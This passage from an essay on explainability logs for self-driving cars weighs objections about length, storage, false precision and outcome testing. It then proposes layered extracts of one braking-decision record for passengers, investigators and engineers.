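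Rombach and colleagues propose a research agenda and have not shown that the approach works in practice. They cite a review that found explainability in only 28 percent of neuro-symbolic publications. But the idea is sound, and it suggests a refinement of the rewritten log, where "estimate" covers entries of very different quality. The margin of error is known for a percentage from 1,000 checks but not for a heat map. Separate marks for measured rates, suggestions from an explanation method and "unknown" would keep readers from giving them equal weight.

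### Objections

One obvious objection is that nobody will read the new log, which has 15 lines for one decision about one object, when a car makes many decisions a minute. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), which concerns self-driving cars, notes that end users often cannot understand or act on the output of existing explanation methods. More detail can also do harm. In the study of used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues, showing people the AI's intermediate assessments made them less likely to overrule its mistakes. Explaining the rules first keeps irrelevant objects out of the log, but the remaining lines still won't suit every reader.

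Storage is a weaker objection, because the text takes up little space and most of its lines do not need to be stored. Engineers can look up reliability figures in a table for each software version and recompute the effect of rival labels in a replay. The car has to keep the scores, history, versions and images. The images are the larger difficulty. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that continuous video recording appears to conflict with privacy rules.

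The charge of false precision is harder to answer. The figure "78 percent, ±2.6" describes other objects at night, though readers could mistake it for a measurement of obj17. The margin covers only sampling error. It does not account for the possibility that the test streets were better lit, or that obj17 belonged to a group with a lower rate, such as crouching people. The log could round the figure to "about 8 in 10", name the group it describes and add the rate for any other relevant group that differs widely. For untested conditions, it should show the word "untested" instead of a number. These steps reduce the problem, but someone still has to choose the groups.

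Other critics would spend the money on testing outcomes instead of explaining decisions. They could argue that if a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles with few injuries, it hardly matters why a car braked on a particular night. Marra and colleagues partly agree. They write that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough. The critics could also cite Oh and Jin, who hold that only a model's past agreement with the world justifies belief in its predictions.

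The critics are right that outcomes should decide whether a fleet may drive at all, since good logs cannot make up for a bad injury rate. But outcomes alone do not identify which part to repair, and data on rare events, such as the dragging in San Francisco, accumulate slowly. The most informative estimates in the new log are also outcome tests, applied to labels instead of whole journeys. A developer who runs those tests anyway can add the results to the log with little extra work.

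### One record for three kinds of reader

Layered reports, which Rombach and colleagues also recommend, answer the objection about length. The system keeps one detailed record and produces a different extract for each kind of reader.

| Reader | Contents | For the braking decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The action, its main reason and any serious doubt | "The car braked for what was probably a person ahead." |
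| Investigator | Every fact that affected the action, with images, versions, test results and marks | The rewritten log and image 8813 |
| Engineer | All objects and discarded candidates, raw scores, heat maps and files for replay | The same, plus every box below the threshold |

The passenger's version is short because passengers usually cannot check or change anything. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) leaves open whether a high degree of transparency helps them, although it calls transparency critical for other groups. The word "probably" should stay because Park and colleagues found that people notice more errors when an AI's reasoning contains such words. "Probably" also expresses the doubt without the false precision of a percentage.

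Layers can also keep confidential details from readers who do not need them. They do not reduce storage, because software needs the detailed record to produce the shorter versions. Any shorter version may also omit something important. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* warns that selective explanations can leave out weak but consequential contributions. Investigators therefore need access to the engineer's layer when their own does not explain an event.

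Short versions of the explanation need testing too. A passenger who reads that the car braked for a person will assume that the label "pedestrian" made the difference. Engineers can check whether it did by changing the label in a replay. If the car would have braked for any object of that size, the sentence is misleading, and "The car braked for something in its path" would be more faithful.
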